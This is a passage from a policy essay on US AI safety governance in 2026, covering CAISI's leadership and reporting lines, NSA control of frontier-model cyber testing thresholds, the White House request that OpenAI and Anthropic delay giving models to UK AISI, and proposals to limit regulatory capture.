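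Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned after about three months, and officials confirmed his departure on July 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also been CAISI's acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped.

An order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI's renaming followed that autumn. NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes a mandate close to the one Howard Lutnick announced in 2025.

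The change in who CAISI reports to may matter more. On November 8, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former officials who declined to be named, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear political appointees will tone down findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money.

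The hope of more influence is reasonable, since CAISI apparently had little say when the administration restricted Mythos and Fable. CAISI was also never legally independent, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. But an official who reports through NIST and the Commerce Department leaves a much fuller record of who gave which instruction than an informal arrangement does, so Congress or a court has more to examine if a finding disappears.

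### Civilian testers and intelligence agencies

The June order gives most of the work on cyber abilities to the NSA, an intelligence agency. Merve Hickok, president of the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, makes the case against this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), but accepts that classifying the tests keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

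She objects that the secrecy extends well beyond the tests themselves. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the GAO, Congress's investigative office. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. By contrast, agencies that approve drugs or judge the safety of cars publish their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also says that nobody can obtain the test criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders can sue for documents about the framework, as Protect Democracy did, but the cyber director's office still withheld the important ones.

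The NSA's main advantage is expertise. Its staff break into foreign computer systems and defend American ones, while CAISI has to borrow that expertise through the TRAINS taskforce. The advantage is smaller for risks other than cyberattacks, because the government's specialists in disease and nuclear weapons mostly work outside the NSA.

It is harder to say which agency would be faster. The NSA has far more staff with security clearances than CAISI has employees, so it is less likely to build up a backlog. But classifying findings can slow repairs. If CAISI's finding about ChatGPT Agent had been classified, OpenAI could hardly have fixed the flaw within a day, because engineers without a clearance could not have read about it until officials wrote an unclassified version.

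Companies also have to trust the tester with a very valuable product. The NSA's two missions can conflict. If a model finds an unknown flaw in common software, the agency's defenders want the manufacturer to fix it, while its spies may want to keep it for their own use. In 2017 hackers published a tool for attacking Windows that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Criminals then used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain. A developer could reasonably worry that the NSA will exploit the flaws a model finds, or that someone will steal the model from the agency.

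Putting a civilian agency in charge doesn't remove this distrust if an intelligence agency influences its work. In 2013, after press reports that the NSA had weakened a method in one of NIST's standards for generating random numbers for encryption, NIST advised people to stop using that method. If companies come to see CAISI as a front for the security agencies, it could lose the trust its voluntary agreements depend on.

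Hickok expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Britain's arrangement suggests a way to combine civilian and intelligence agencies. UK AISI belongs to a civilian ministry and publishes its results. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, helped it with the Zero Energy range.

In-house testing is easier to defend when the government is the customer. A military agency that tests its own purchases suffers much of the harm from a mistake, unlike an agency that reviews a model for public release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a separate American plan that makes testing and reliability terms of the contract.

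### The NSA sets the threshold and applies it

The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets it, but IAPS, a think tank, reads the order as giving that decision to the director too, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this lets the same person set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

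A reviewer who can repeat a test and choose which result to use can strongly influence whether a model counts as covered. Suppose a model is covered if it completes at least 5 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack, and its true success rate is 40 percent. In a single test, it has about a 37 percent chance of reaching the threshold by luck. If the reviewer runs the test three times, that chance rises to 75 percent if they use the highest result and falls to 5 percent if they use the lowest. The reviewer can favor the answer they want without falsifying a score. An honest reviewer could do the same unintentionally by repeating only the tests with surprising results.

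Many agencies both write a standard and decide who meets it, as the FDA does for drugs. The NSA's position is unusual because the threshold is secret, so a developer can't tell whether it has changed since the last model, and because the order creates no procedure for contesting the decision. The research centres that Iris Liu proposes as assessors could repeat a sample of the tests without making them public. The NSA could also fix the number of attempts in advance, as UK AISI does when it preregisters its evaluations.

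The stakes are limited for now, because a covered model only qualifies for a voluntary review. They would be much higher if a law made the review compulsory, because a director who wanted to help a company could then exempt its model by setting the threshold just above the model's score.

### American tests before British ones

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the report to Politico, which cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

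Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from Cairncross's office. The American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The reasoning resembles that for trusted partners, but British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If American organisations repair their systems first and Britain has to wait, British systems stay exposed for longer.

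UK AISI's accident in July would be another argument for limiting who holds unprotected models, though the official didn't make that argument. But OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar accidents.

The request changes the order of testing but doesn't forbid British tests. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI says it submitted the same model to the American government, so both governments can evidently examine a model before release. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic may have refused this voluntary test because the American government wanted it to. If so, the refusal is poor evidence that British testers need a legal right of access, because a British law would have left the company facing conflicting demands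 from two governments.

On September 22, two days before the story was first reported, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, calls the request the second blow to UK AISI that month. The institute can still test a released product as any customer would, but it can't test a version without safeguards.

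Testing in sequence also takes longer than testing side by side. Suppose the American review takes 30 days, the British one takes three weeks, and the developer wants to release the model on day 30. If both reviews start on day 0, both finish in time. If the British have to wait for the Americans, the developer must either postpone the release to day 51 or release without the British results. A developer that first gives the model to trusted partners for four weeks could avoid the problem by letting UK AISI test it then. The White House would have to accept a foreign government body as a partner, and the framework reportedly leaves unclear whether it would.

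Losing the British results could harm Americans too, since OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI but not CAISI with finding vulnerabilities in their summer models. If each institute independently had a 50 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, having both test before release would raise the chance of finding it to 75 percent.

The two governments still cooperate. The British government said UK AISI continues to work closely with the United States and both companies, and NIST's news page lists a joint exercise by the two institutes. But UK AISI's early access now depends partly on officials in Washington. That weakens the case Prime Minister Andy Burnham made in New York that same week for giving the institute a leading role in AI safety worldwide. Trump called the idea of worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme".

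### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's new task force moves AI policy closer to the White House. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), the task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a copy of the Associated Press article, quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank. He argues that by appointing Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, the administration is presenting model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He worries that this will crowd out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Andrew Ferguson's presence partly addresses this concern, since the Federal Trade Commission enforces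 consumer law. Trump also told the force to deal with consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations, but consulting these groups doesn't give them a say in its decisions.

The force has to both judge AI's risks and keep America ahead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". CAISI has similar duties, but it can produce measurements that outsiders can check. The force will produce recommendations, which make it harder to see how much weight its members gave to each aim. After the force's 120 days end, the administration may extend its work or transfer it to another body, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

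On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force on AI, which will be its main contact with Clayton's. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that federal prosecutors should notify the department's task force, when it asks, before they open an investigation involving AI, seek charges or settle a case. This could prevent two offices from pursuing the same company in contradictory ways. It also gives political appointees in Washington a chance to intervene before anyone outside the department knows a case exists.

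### Limits on capture and political control

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. CAISI is at risk of this because it needs companies' consent to test their models, represents their interests abroad and recruits from the same small pool of experts as they do. Political control works through dismissals, budgets and instructions. A captured tester plays down a model's flaws, while a politicised one might exaggerate them if the developer is out of favour. Anthropic has reason to worry about political control, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted online that his department had "kicked" the company out of its building for good.

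A statute could fix CAISI's duties, and the bills to establish it in law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quietly reassign its work. Protecting the director from dismissal is more difficult. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single head of the federal consumer-finance agency from removal by the president. That agency could sue and fine companies, so a director who only tests and advises might be in a different legal position, but a president could still challenge the protection in court.

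Congress could also rely on its own agency, the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and whom the president can't dismiss. The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots show that it can examine products on the market. It doesn't have access to unreleased models, but with a clear mandate and staff with security clearances, it could audit the NSA's decisions and report to Congress on whether officials had treated similar models alike.

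Fixed deadlines make it harder for officials to punish a company by leaving its model in a queue, and they make it less useful for a company to have friends who can speed up the review. But deadlines work only if they cover every step, because an official who must finish the tests in 30 days could still take months to approve the trusted partners.

Published criteria would limit favouritism without revealing the tests. The NSA could publish the kinds of ability it measures, how many attempts it makes and how it treats borderline results, but keep the questions secret, as examination boards do. The Federation of American Scientists wants trusted partners to be chosen by criteria based on what an organisation does. If any hospital network or electricity company that met those criteria could apply, a refusal would need an explanation.

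CAISI could also keep individual findings secret for only a limited time. Security researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. CAISI could do the same with its assessments, which would protect users while the developer worked on a repair and still let the public see the result. If a finding about biological weapons would stay dangerous indefinitely, CAISI could publish a summary without the instructions.

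Without an appeal, a company that thinks officials have misjudged its model can only complain to the same officials or lobby the president. An appeal is harder when evidence is classified, but still possible. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A developer in a voluntary review would have a weaker claim, because it has not lost property it already owned. Congress could give developers the same right by statute, and let a judge or a cleared expert examine the classified evidence.

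Martijn Rasser's proposal that allies accept one another's tests would reduce any single government's control, because a developer could cite a second opinion. One precedent is the Common Criteria, under which about 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for ordinary computer products. The NSA oversees the American side, so it already has experience relying on foreign laboratories. But that arrangement covers fixed products and routine levels of security, and the countries agreed on the tests beforehand. Frontier models change quickly, and governments may not want to reveal their most sensitive tests even to allies.

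UK AISI and CAISI could begin with less secret tests, such as those of safeguards against jailbreaks. If they agreed on how to run these tests, each could accept the other's results and spend its time on other work. For tests before release, this would still depend on the White House letting UK AISI have American models early enough to finish its share.
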